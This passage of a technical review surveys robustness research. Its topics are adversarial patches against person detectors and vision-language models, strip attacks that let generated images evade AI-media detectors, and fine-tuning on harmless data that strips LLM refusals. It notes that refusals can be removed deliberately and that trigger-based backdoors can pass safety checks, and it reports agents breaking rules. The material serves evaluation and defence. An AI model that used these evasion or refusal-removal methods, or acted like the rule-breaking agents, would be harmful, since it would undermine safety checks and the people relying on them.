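| 100 | 0.165 | 0.233 |

The last row represents full fine-tuning. Every weight doubles, so the total doubles and its sign stays the same. The classifier therefore makes the same decision as before on every input, attacked or not, so it cannot have become more vulnerable. In the intermediate rows, the corrected requirement is slightly stricter than before fine-tuning, which is the opposite of what the paper infers.

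The measured curves don't depend on this derivation. They also fit poorly with the idea that the number of trained weights determines the outcome. Linear probing trains the fewest weights of the seven methods but had the worst trade-off on three of the five datasets.

### Patches against small vision-language models

An attacker on a street can wear a printed pattern but cannot edit a camera's pixels. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) designed such patterns against eleven models that draw a box around a person in a picture. Six were object detectors, which output boxes with confidence scores. The other five were vision-language models small enough to run on a robot or vehicle. These take a written request and write out the box's coordinates.

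The researchers optimized one square patch per model and pasted it digitally onto the middle of each person. A patch can cause a failure just by hiding part of the body, so they counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain gray square of the same size. They tested the patches on 331 new pictures like those used to design them, then on street scenes from a public Waymo dataset. The table shows how often a patch made some of the models return no box or put the box in the wrong place.

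| Model | Type | Similar pictures: no box | Similar pictures: wrong box | Street scenes: no box | Street scenes: wrong box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector | 72.8% | 5.5% | 81.5% | 4.6% |
| Grounding DINO-Tiny | Detector | 49.4% | 14.2% | 8.8% | 53.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 56.7% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 30.8% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language | 53.4% | 1.9% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
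| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 0.0% | 20.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% |

The total failure rates of the two families overlap, so replacing a detector with a vision-language model would not necessarily make a vehicle safer. The vehicle's path planner can detect from a missing box that something may be wrong, especially if there was a box a moment earlier. A misplaced box is harder to detect because it looks like any other box, and these vision-language models attach no confidence score to it. For InternVL3-2B, the total failure rate on street scenes fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, but the share of failures that the planner could not detect from the output rose from about 2% to 87%.

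The output format explains part of the difference. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin each box with a special token, and their patches work by making that token less likely. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates as ordinary text, so its patch can move the box but doesn't stop the model from writing one. The format doesn't explain why the street scenes changed the kind of failure so much.

InternVL3-2B's result is also less general than it looks, because the model found the person in only 27.6% of street scenes with no patch. The attack figures cover only the 305 of 999 scenes in which it found the person behind the gray square. A developer who tested the model on ordinary street pictures would have rejected it before considering attacks. PaliGemma 2-3B found the person in 86.7% of unpatched scenes, and its shift toward wrong boxes was smaller.

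The wording of the request also mattered. MiniCPM-V 4.6, the most robust of the eleven models on the similar pictures, failed on 9.2% of them with the request used to design its patch. With the same patch, it failed on 42.7% when the request began "Identify the person" instead. A ranking based on one request may therefore not hold for another. The researchers had full access to each model and never printed a patch, so the figures do not show how often a patterned shirt would work outdoors. Because they compared released models of different designs, the results also can't show what fine-tuning contributed.

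### Detectors of AI-generated images

People who post fake pictures have a motive to fool detection software, and sharing sites resize and compress whatever they post. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) studied these two problems together in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*. They trained detectors, including a linear probe on CLIP, to distinguish photographs from pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. The attack could change only a strip at the top or bottom of the picture, where memes often have captions, and could change each pixel in that strip by at most 16/255.

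A change that fools a detector on the original file may not fool it after compression, so the researchers optimized each change for its average effect over many random combinations of resizing, compression and screenshot-like distortion. They used these steps to imitate a sharing site and did not upload any pictures to a real one.

The CLIP detector's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.705 under this attack, and the share of fakes that it labeled real rose from 5.5% to 78%. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.17 to 0.25, so a moderator who relied on its confidence would also have been misled more often. Even before the attack, this error was high for a detector that separated fakes from real pictures almost perfectly. A weaker attack, which reused one change for many pictures, caused the detector to label 34.5% of fakes real.

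The size of the main effect is uncertain because the paper's results are inconsistent. In a second analysis of reportedly the same detector and attack, the AUC is 0.938 and 35.6% of fakes pass as real, close to the result for the reused change. The reported accuracy of 88.5% under the stronger attack is also impossible if half the test pictures were fake, since missing 78% of the fakes would limit accuracy to 61%. The attack clearly works, but its true success rate could be less than half the headline figure.

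The near-perfect score before the attack may also be misleading. The photographs came from STL-10, whose images are only 96 pixels wide, so the researchers had to enlarge them. The detectors may have partly learned to recognize enlarged pictures, much as the networks of Zech and colleagues learned to recognize hospitals.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Language models can also lose robustness without any attacker. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first well-known demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two safety-trained assistants, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), both fine-tuned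 assistants gave more harmful responses on average than the originals.

This matters to ordinary developers because a filter that removes harmful training examples would find nothing to remove. A company could fine-tune an assistant on its own customer questions, see better answers and never learn that the assistant now complies with requests it used to refuse. Someone who wants to remove those refusals could also do so deliberately, using data that look innocent.

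Later studies found a loss of safety training in some settings but not in others, which fits the mixed results from the audit of public fine-tunes. The findings differ partly because the studies used different models and training methods, and partly because of how they measured the loss.

### Variation between runs

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, from Meta and Mistral, on Alpaca and Dolly after removing any questions related to safety. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples, among other things. They then gave each model 440 harmful requests in 44 categories and used another language model to judge how many it fulfilled.

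In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned for four passes through Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests in one run and 82% in another, a difference of about 40 requests from a choice that developers normally ignore. Several of the safety changes in the audit of public fine-tunes were smaller than this. Some of the variation arose because these models choose each word of an answer partly at random. One model produced a rebuke the first time it was given a hateful request and complied the second time.

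The increase in harmful answers was larger than the variation and appeared in every combination of model and dataset, but it may not reflect a loss of safety training. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, the versions from before instruction tuning. A model without instruction tuning may fail to fulfill a harmful request because it rambles rather than because it refuses. If so, fine-tuning on Dolly would raise the score by teaching the model to answer questions, even though the model rarely refused to begin with.

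The same possibility complicates one of the paper's tests. The researchers had the Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on those answers. It became far less harmful than the models trained on the original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was safer than before training. They conclude that new content causes the damage, not the process of fine-tuning. But training a rambling model on its own answers would also have done little to make it better at answering, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

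The harmfulness score of GPT-4o-mini, a finished assistant, went down after the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's website. A safety evaluation appeared in the training log, and OpenAI warned the researchers that their account had broken its rules on political campaigning, probably because some test questions asked for political persuasion. OpenAI seems to add protection during or after customers' fine-tuning, which is good for its customers but prevents outsiders from measuring what the training did to the weights.

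### Parameter-efficient methods compared

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, avoided the starting-point problem by using four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. They used four parameter-efficient methods to fine-tune these models on harmless conversations. LoRA and IA³ change how the network processes its input, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning leave the network unchanged and learn a string of artificial tokens to attach to every input.

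After the researchers removed models that had failed or could no longer hold a conversation, 235 remained. Their average safety score on 330 harmful requests fell by 2.58 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. Models tuned with LoRA and IA³ tended to become slightly safer, while those tuned with artificial tokens tended to become less safe. The changes varied more than three times as much under P-Tuning as under IA³.

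The average gives each method about equal weight, although developers don't use them equally. Of 49,982 parameter-efficient models on Hugging Face whose settings the team could read, 48,007 used LoRA and about 1,100 used one of the two methods that did worst. The typical developer's risk is therefore probably closer to the LoRA result than to the average.

The results also depended on the starting model. Gemma, which started with a high safety score of 92, was the only model whose average safety fell significantly. Mistral had less safety to lose, since it started at 55 and its documentation mentions no safety training, but its results varied the most. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data had no consistent effect.

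A smaller experiment used a set of programming tasks to fine-tune another 96 models, and their safety did fall significantly. But when Taraghi and colleagues compared these runs with conversation runs that used the same model, method and settings, the difference in safety was not significant, so the result does not show that code is more dangerous than conversation.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

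Three papers from 2026 offer explanations for the loss of safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. They fine-tuned assistants from the Llama and Qwen families on randomly chosen Alpaca examples and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%.

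| Model and method | Complied before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

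Full fine-tuning on 100 examples updated the weights only 25 times, yet it removed most refusals. It also lowered the Llama model's general knowledge score by almost 14 points, and training on 5,000 examples lowered it nearly to the level of guessing. A developer would probably notice such damage and train more gently, so the LoRA rows are a better guide to careful practice. In those rows, 100 examples did almost no harm, while 5,000 seriously harmed one model and did little harm to the other.

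Guo, Chen and colleagues converted the network's internal state after each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned Llama model, words typical of a refusal still became more likely from layer to layer, but the likelihood of words typical of compliance started rising earlier and ended higher.

They also copied the safe model's internal state into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the point where the answer begins. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than they suggest that the final layer causes the failure. After that layer, the network only has to convert its state into word scores, so copying the state almost has to restore the answer, wherever the damage occurred.

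The ease of repair is better evidence that knowledge of which requests are harmful survives fine-tuning. Ten safety examples returned compliance with harmful requests to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000. In a version that had received extra safety training, making the model begin its answer with an apology cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without any more training, even though an apology contains no information about which requests are harmful.

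Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights during training instead of comparing only the start and end. They made a harmful version of each assistant and treated the difference between its weights and the original's as a "danger direction", $V$. At each step $t$ they measured how far the weights had moved that way:

$$p(t) = (\theta_t - \theta_0)\cdot\frac{V}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

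Here $\theta_0$ is the full set of weights before training and $\theta_t$ is the full set at step $t$. Across three assistants and two harmless datasets, $p$ rose steadily. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fastest part of the drift, then collapsed to below 1 as the drift slowed. A developer who checked the model halfway through could have concluded that the training was safe. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, safety similarly declined slowly at first and collapsed late. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca, whose safety declined more evenly.

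Movement in the danger direction may not be specific to danger, since some of it could come from learning to answer directly. The researchers built the harmful version by training it to give direct answers to harmful questions, and Dolly teaches direct answers to harmless ones. Comparison with a direction made from a different harmless dataset would show how much of the shared movement comes from learning to answer directly.

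The third paper, *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), proposes that training an assistant to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it more willing to answer harmful ones. Nakao and Takemoto suggested something similar for medical models. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that ordinary harmless datasets did comparatively modest damage, because they contain few requests that the assistant used to refuse.

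The three explanations are mostly compatible. In each, harmless training strengthens a general tendency to answer, which then competes with refusal, and the model need not forget what is harmful. In all three, some harmless examples also do much more damage than others, but the difference is one of degree. When Guo, Chen and colleagues picked the 100 examples that should have conflicted least with safety, full fine-tuning still raised the Llama model's compliance to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples.

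The studies disagree mainly about how quickly fine-tuning erodes safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues saw refusals collapse within 25 updates, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues usually saw safety decline slowly before it collapsed. Their settings differed enough to explain this. For full fine-tuning, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate one-tenth as large, and even the examples they had ranked as riskiest produced only 10.7% compliance in Qwen3-8B. The two teams also used different models and test questions, so the effect of the learning rate can't be isolated, but the results suggest that lowering it may protect refusals as much as better data would.

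### Protective methods and their costs

LoRA is the cheapest protection, since many developers already use it to save money. It helped greatly after training on 100 examples, but less reliably after 5,000. Guo, Chen and colleagues also tested a training method that favors weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. It cut the Qwen assistant's compliance after 100 examples from 63.6% to 32.7%, but made little difference to either assistant after 5,000.

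Adding a few safety examples afterward takes almost no computing, and most scores on standard tests barely changed, though in one case accuracy on a yes-or-no reading test fell by more than 10 points. Multiple-choice knowledge tests would not detect over-refusal, so a developer who repairs a model this way would also need to test it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Another approach is to remove the risky training examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored each example by whether it pushed the weights more toward the danger direction than toward a safe one. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on five sets of 1,000 Dolly examples, from the riskiest to the safest, and the resulting models complied with 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% of harmful requests. Scores from this model also ranked the sets correctly for a version four times as large, which would reduce the compute needed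 for scoring. But someone first has to train a harmful model and a safe one to define the directions, and a developer who kept only the safest examples would lose much of the data.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, designed a filter for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. It does not need a harmful model for comparison. Each training example $x$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(x) = g\bigl(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, x)\bigr)\cdot\nabla_\theta S(\theta_0)$$

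$L$ is the loss on the example, and $g$ turns the gradient of $L$ into the change that training would subtract from the weights. $S$ measures how much more likely the model is to begin its answer to a harmful request with "I", as in "I can't help with that", than with "Sure". A high score means that training on the example would lower $S$ and so make a refusal less likely. The score approximates the difference the example would make if the company fine-tuned the model twice, with and without it. Repeating that fine-tuning for thousands of examples would take far too much computation.

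The company first fine-tunes the model as usual and tests its safety. If the model passes, the customer gets it. If it fails, the company scores every example, removes the worst and restarts fine-tuning from the original model. It then checks both safety and usefulness, adjusts the cutoff for removing examples if necessary, and rejects the job if no cutoff works.

Across the tests, GradShield kept compliance with harmful requests below 6% while preserving performance on the customer's task, and it did better than every other method tested. Scoring takes about as much compute as one pass through the data. For a job of three passes, a failed safety check would raise the total from three passes to about seven, counting the discarded run, the scoring and the second run. Most of the tests needed only one round of filtering, but each additional round adds another complete run.

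Hu, Huang and colleagues tested the filter on ordinary datasets mixed with various amounts of harmful data. Filtering such data is a realistic problem for a company that accepts files from strangers, but it is easier than finding the few damaging examples in a dataset where everything looks harmless. They also excluded attacks that hide harmful content in code or make it appear only after a secret trigger, because a model trained that way can pass the safety check.

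The method assumes that the safety check is accurate. Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that a single test of a single run may not be, so a company that relied on one would release some models that passed by chance and spend money filtering others that failed by chance. Repeating the test would reduce the effect of randomness in the model's answers. Variation from the random seed matters less to the company, which only has to judge the model it is about to release, but it means that a dataset that passed once could produce an unsafe model the next time.

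## Requirements, and studies that measure several properties together

Laws and official guidance call for several kinds of reliability at once, but most don't set a minimum score. The experiments in the last two sections usually measured only one or two properties, so they can't show whether a fine-tuned model would meet all of these requirements. Two larger studies, one of image classifiers and one of AI agents, measured many properties of the same models. Both found that a model can improve a lot in one respect and hardly at all in another.

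### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). High-risk systems include remote biometric identification and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product.

Article 15 covers three of the five properties fairly directly. Developers must state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in themselves or their surroundings. This is close to shift robustness, though the term "distribution shift" doesn't appear in the article. Where appropriate, security measures must address adversarial examples, poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. The last of these matters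 for fine-tuning because a developer who downloads a pre-trained model may inherit a weakness that someone planted in it.

The article does not mention calibration or out-of-distribution detection. A developer might still use them to meet its resilience requirement, for example in a fail-safe plan that refers unfamiliar or uncertain cases to a doctor.

Article 15 sets no numbers and does not define "appropriate". It calls on the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. More exact requirements could come from harmonised standards. Developers who follow these technical documents are legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on developers' quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still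 under development.

The missing standards were one reason the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under an amendment signed on July 8, 2026, Article 15 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, it will apply from August 2, 2028. The clinic's tissue classifier is a diagnostic product, so it would probably fall under the later date.

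Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It isn't obvious whether fine-tuning an old classifier on new images would count as a significant design change.

### FDA and NIST guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that reads scans. Its most relevant document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a draft of nonbinding recommendations to manufacturers. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

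Michelle Tarver of the FDA's device center described the agency's expectations at a conference that MedTech Dive covered in April 2026. She said manufacturers must train their algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should also validate them in that population. These expectations address accuracy and some kinds of distribution shift. Validation would expose a classifier that works in city hospitals but fails in rural clinics, if the manufacturer had listed rural clinics as intended users.

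The draft also covers monitoring after release, and its cybersecurity section includes adversarial examples under the name "model evasion". It calls for evidence suited to each device's purpose and sets no single pass mark for all devices.

A separate FDA guidance, already final, covers planned changes to a device. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, it recommends that a manufacturer describe the changes, explain how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A company could use such a plan to fine-tune its classifier every year on recent images. The agency is at an earlier stage with devices that use generative AI, and in August it issued a discussion paper asking how it should evaluate them before sale and monitor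 them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and applies to any industry. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) summarize its four functions in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. "Govern" covers accountability and control of changes, "map" describes the context in which an organization uses a system, "measure" includes testing and monitoring, and "manage" deals with reducing the risks.

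In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST treats accuracy and robustness as parts of a system's validity and reliability, and it lists adversarial examples among the security concerns. Organizations using the framework also evaluate whether a system can fail safely outside the limits of its knowledge, which is closely related to out-of-distribution detection. The framework sets no numerical threshold because each organization decides how much risk to accept.

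### Failure targets in aviation

In aviation, the permitted failure rate can be as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour, according to Corso and colleagues. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That target covers only catastrophic failures, so it isn't directly comparable with a classifier's error rate, which counts every mistake.

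Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing alone. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that $\lambda$ is below $10^{-9}$, an engineer would need

$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \times 10^{9} \text{ hours}$$

without a single failure, or about 340,000 years of operation. Aircraft designers therefore also analyze how each part can fail, and they add backups that take over when one does.

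Article 15 suggests backups for AI systems too, but a backup helps less when it shares the main system's weaknesses. Suppose two classifiers each miss one cancer in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same cancer about once in a million cases. If half of each classifier's misses are on the same slides, both will miss about one in 2,000. Two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network could easily have this problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying the failure rates of separate components.

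A failure rate taken from aviation would also be the wrong requirement for many uses of AI. Corso and colleagues point out that medicine sometimes tolerates much higher failure rates because the alternative is risky too. Their study therefore has no pass mark and only compares models with one another.

### Five scores and their average

Corso and colleagues' study is from 2023 and covers only image classifiers, but it measured all five properties on more than 500 models. It used three real-world tasks from WILDS, a public collection of datasets with natural shifts. Camelyon17 is the lymph-node task from the clinic example. In iWildCam, models identify 182 animal species in pictures from motion-triggered cameras and are tested on pictures from cameras they have not seen. In FMoW, they classify satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, training on images from before 2013 and testing on later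 ones.

Each property gets a score, and higher scores are better. The table applies the formulas to invented figures for the clinic's classifier. In the formulas, $p$ is accuracy on familiar images, $p_i$ is accuracy on the shifted set $i$, and $p_{\text{adv}}$ is accuracy under attack.

| Property | Formula | Classifier's results | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $p$ | 90% | 0.90 |
| Shift robustness | $\frac{1}{3}\sum_i p_i/p$ | 72%, 81% and 90% on three shifted sets | 0.90 |
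| Adversarial robustness | $p_{\text{adv}}/p$ | 18% | 0.20 |
| Calibration | $1 - \text{average ECE}/0.5$ | Average error of 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Average AUC of four detectors | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The overall score is a weighted average of the five property scores. Corso and colleagues gave every property the same weight, so this classifier scores 0.75.

Two of the shifted sets contain real changes, such as a new hospital, and the third contains lightly corrupted images. The calibration score averages the expected calibration error over the familiar images and all three shifted sets. It divides that average by 0.5 because a two-way classifier that is always certain, but right only half the time, has an error of 0.5. The attack score combines four attack methods, so a model is less likely to look strong just because one method works poorly against it.

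These definitions can give a useless model a high score. A classifier that calls every slide healthy with confidence 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.5 on a test in which half the slides show cancer. It scores 1 for both kinds of robustness, because neither a new hospital nor an attacker can change its answer, and 1 for calibration, because its confidence matches its accuracy. Its confidence never varies, so it scores 0.5 for out-of-distribution detection. Its average is 0.80, higher than the working classifier's 0.75. Its low accuracy makes the problem easy to spot, but the same definitions could also inflate the score of a mediocre model whose faults are less obvious.

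### Results from 521 models

Of the 521 models, 234 were already available from WILDS. Corso and colleagues trained the other 287, choosing the training settings at random to avoid tuning them. The table gives each method's gain in overall score, averaged over the three tasks, where the paper's main findings state one.

| Method | Gain in overall score | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Combining up to five models in an ensemble | About 0.12 | Improved everything except out-of-distribution detection |
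| Fine-tuning large pre-trained models | About 0.08 | Largest gains on wildlife pictures were in shift robustness and out-of-distribution detection |
| Training on randomly altered copies of images | About 0.08 | Largest gain was in calibration |
| Adversarial training | – | Only method that consistently improved adversarial robustness |
| Rescaling confidence after training | – | Nearly always improved calibration, left the rest alone |
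| Training that takes account of groups, such as hospitals | – | Did not consistently improve shift robustness, its main purpose |

Because the overall score is the average of five property scores, a gain of 0.08 could mean 0.08 more on every property or 0.40 more on one. Fine-tuning produced a smaller gain on Camelyon17 than on the other tasks, mainly because the fine-tuned models had low adversarial robustness there. That might not matter to a clinic worried about natural shift, but it would disappoint a buyer who expected fine-tuning to improve the classifier in every way.

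On the wildlife pictures, Corso and colleagues also compared four kinds of pre-training, including CLIP, which learns from captions, and a method that trains the network to fill in hidden parts of an image. All four substantially improved shift robustness, calibration and out-of-distribution detection, and filling in hidden parts most reliably gave high shift robustness. Larger networks did slightly better in almost every respect. Across the tasks, the largest network was also less sensitive to the random training settings, which would help a developer who can run only a few training runs.

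Adversarial training takes about ten times as long as ordinary training, and its side effects varied by task. With the wildlife pictures, it always reduced accuracy and shift robustness. The other two tasks had no such consistent pattern, so Corso and colleagues drew no general conclusion about how it affects calibration and shift robustness.

The gains in overall score are probably somewhat inflated. Each was measured by comparing a method's best model with the best baseline, and a method with more attempts is more likely to produce a very good model by luck. The ensembles had an extra advantage because each reported ensemble was the best of 50 random combinations, judged by accuracy on a separate set of familiar images. Adding a fifth model to an ensemble of four helped little.

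Corso and colleagues also tested whether a model that does well on one property tends to do well on another. They sorted the models into seven groups by method and subtracted each group's average from its members' scores. They then calculated $R^2$ for each pair of properties, which is the share of the variation in one property that a linear fit to the other explains. This share was below 0.2 for most pairs, so a developer who picks the most accurate model learns little about its calibration or its resistance to attack.

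There were a few exceptions. Models that were more robust to shift also tended to be better calibrated on all three tasks, mostly because of the fine-tuned models. Accuracy and adversarial robustness had a weak negative relationship. On the satellite images, out-of-distribution detection was related to several other properties.

Corso and colleagues conclude that improving one property doesn't constrain the others, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. An $R^2$ of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which is far from negligible. Subtracting each group's average also removes any trade-off that comes from the choice of method. Adversarial training always lowered accuracy on the wildlife pictures, but the calculation can't detect this because it sets every method's average to zero. The low $R^2$ values better support the claim that a developer using one method can look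 for a model that does well on several properties at once.

They also suggest that developers could combine methods that each target one property. Rescaling confidence is the best example, since it changes how certain a model is without changing its answers. Combining adversarial training with fine-tuning is less predictable, because both change the features the model uses. Corso and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning could improve adversarial robustness.

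### Gains and losses from fine-tuning

The 0.08 gain from fine-tuning and the losses in earlier sections are measured against different baselines, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Corso and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with WILDS baselines trained conventionally to minimize errors on the training data, with no special method for reliability. Kumar, Wortsman and their colleagues compared fully fine-tuned models with the same pre-trained model before fine-tuning or after a lighter kind of training.

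Suppose a conventional baseline gets 50% of shifted images right, while a pre-trained model that can already do the task gets 75% right before fine-tuning and 68% afterwards. Fine-tuning lowers the model's shifted accuracy by 7 points but leaves it 18 points above the baseline. The 18-point advantage matters when a developer is deciding whether to use the pre-trained model, and the 7-point drop matters when deciding how to fine-tune it.

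The measures differ as well, so a fine-tuned model could do well on Corso and colleagues' ratio and still have no effective robustness.

### What an average hides

Two models can have the same overall score and fail in completely different circumstances:

| Model | Accuracy | Shift robustness | Adversarial robustness | Calibration | Out-of-distribution detection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
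| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

On shifted images, model A is right 72% of the time (0.90 × 0.80) and model B 54%. Under attack, A is right only 9% of the time and B about 53%. A clinic that controls its own microscope would therefore do better with A, and a website that screens pictures uploaded by people trying to evade it would do better with B.

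Corso and colleagues acknowledge that the average loses detail, and recommend choosing the weights to suit the application. If adversarial robustness has weight $w$ and the other four properties share the rest equally, the scores become

$$A = 0.875 - 0.775w, \qquad B = 0.725 - 0.025w$$

The models tie only at $w = 0.2$, the equal weighting. B wins at any higher weight, and A wins at any lower one.

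A buyer for whom some failures are unacceptable needs a separate minimum score for each property involved. Changing the weights isn't enough, because in any weighted average a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. If the website can't use a model with adversarial robustness below 0.5, setting that as the minimum would rule out model A, however well calibrated it was. Choosing the minimum is harder than calculating the average, because it depends on how often people will attack the site and how much harm a successful attack would do.

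### Twelve metrics for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents based on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They defined twelve metrics using ideas about reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Metrics |
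|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much normal accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, whether successes get higher confidence than failures, and the Brier score, which reflects both |
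| Safety | How often the agent breaks no rule, and how severe its violations are |

The robustness metrics are ratios like those of Corso and colleagues, except that they can't exceed 1. There is no metric for adversarial robustness or for whether an agent recognizes a task it wasn't built for.

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Most agents' calibration looked better on those 26 tasks. An agent that solves a task with high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

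Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence, and another language model judged whether it had broken any rules.

The metric for consistent outcomes is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

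where $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ the share of successful runs on task $t$. With four successes in five runs, $p_t$ is 0.8, so the task scores $(1.6 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. Three successes give 0.04. Five successes give 1, and so do five failures, because the metric is about repeatability and not skill. Rabanser and colleagues corrected this formula after readers found a mistake in an early preprint, so figures that others quoted from the preprint may be out of date.

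The steep drop from 1 to 0.36 after one failure is reasonable because an 80% success rate is a real problem for a task that an agent must do every day. If the runs are independent, the agent will almost certainly succeed at least once in five days, but it has only a 33% chance of succeeding on all five. The score is slightly too high on average when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.2 because four or five of the results sometimes match by luck.

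### Why agents' reliability lagged behind their accuracy

Over about 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability. Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run, and they tended to take similar actions in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

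Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from the metrics themselves. Suppose an old agent always solves 20% of its tasks and always fails the rest, so its outcome consistency is 1. A new agent always solves the same 20% and solves each of the others half the time. Accuracy triples to 60%, but outcome consistency, measured over many runs, falls to 0.2. Most people would prefer the new agent, especially if they can check its work and run it again. Someone who needs to know in advance which tasks will succeed might prefer the old one.

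Some of the robustness metrics also had little room to improve, because most models already kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more, by amounts that varied widely between models. For example, an agent might handle a database error but fail when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Calibration and safety improved more clearly. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their success rates better, especially for Anthropic's Claude models. On GAIA, however, the agents did not get noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. A supervisor therefore cannot rely on good calibration alone to decide which answers to check.

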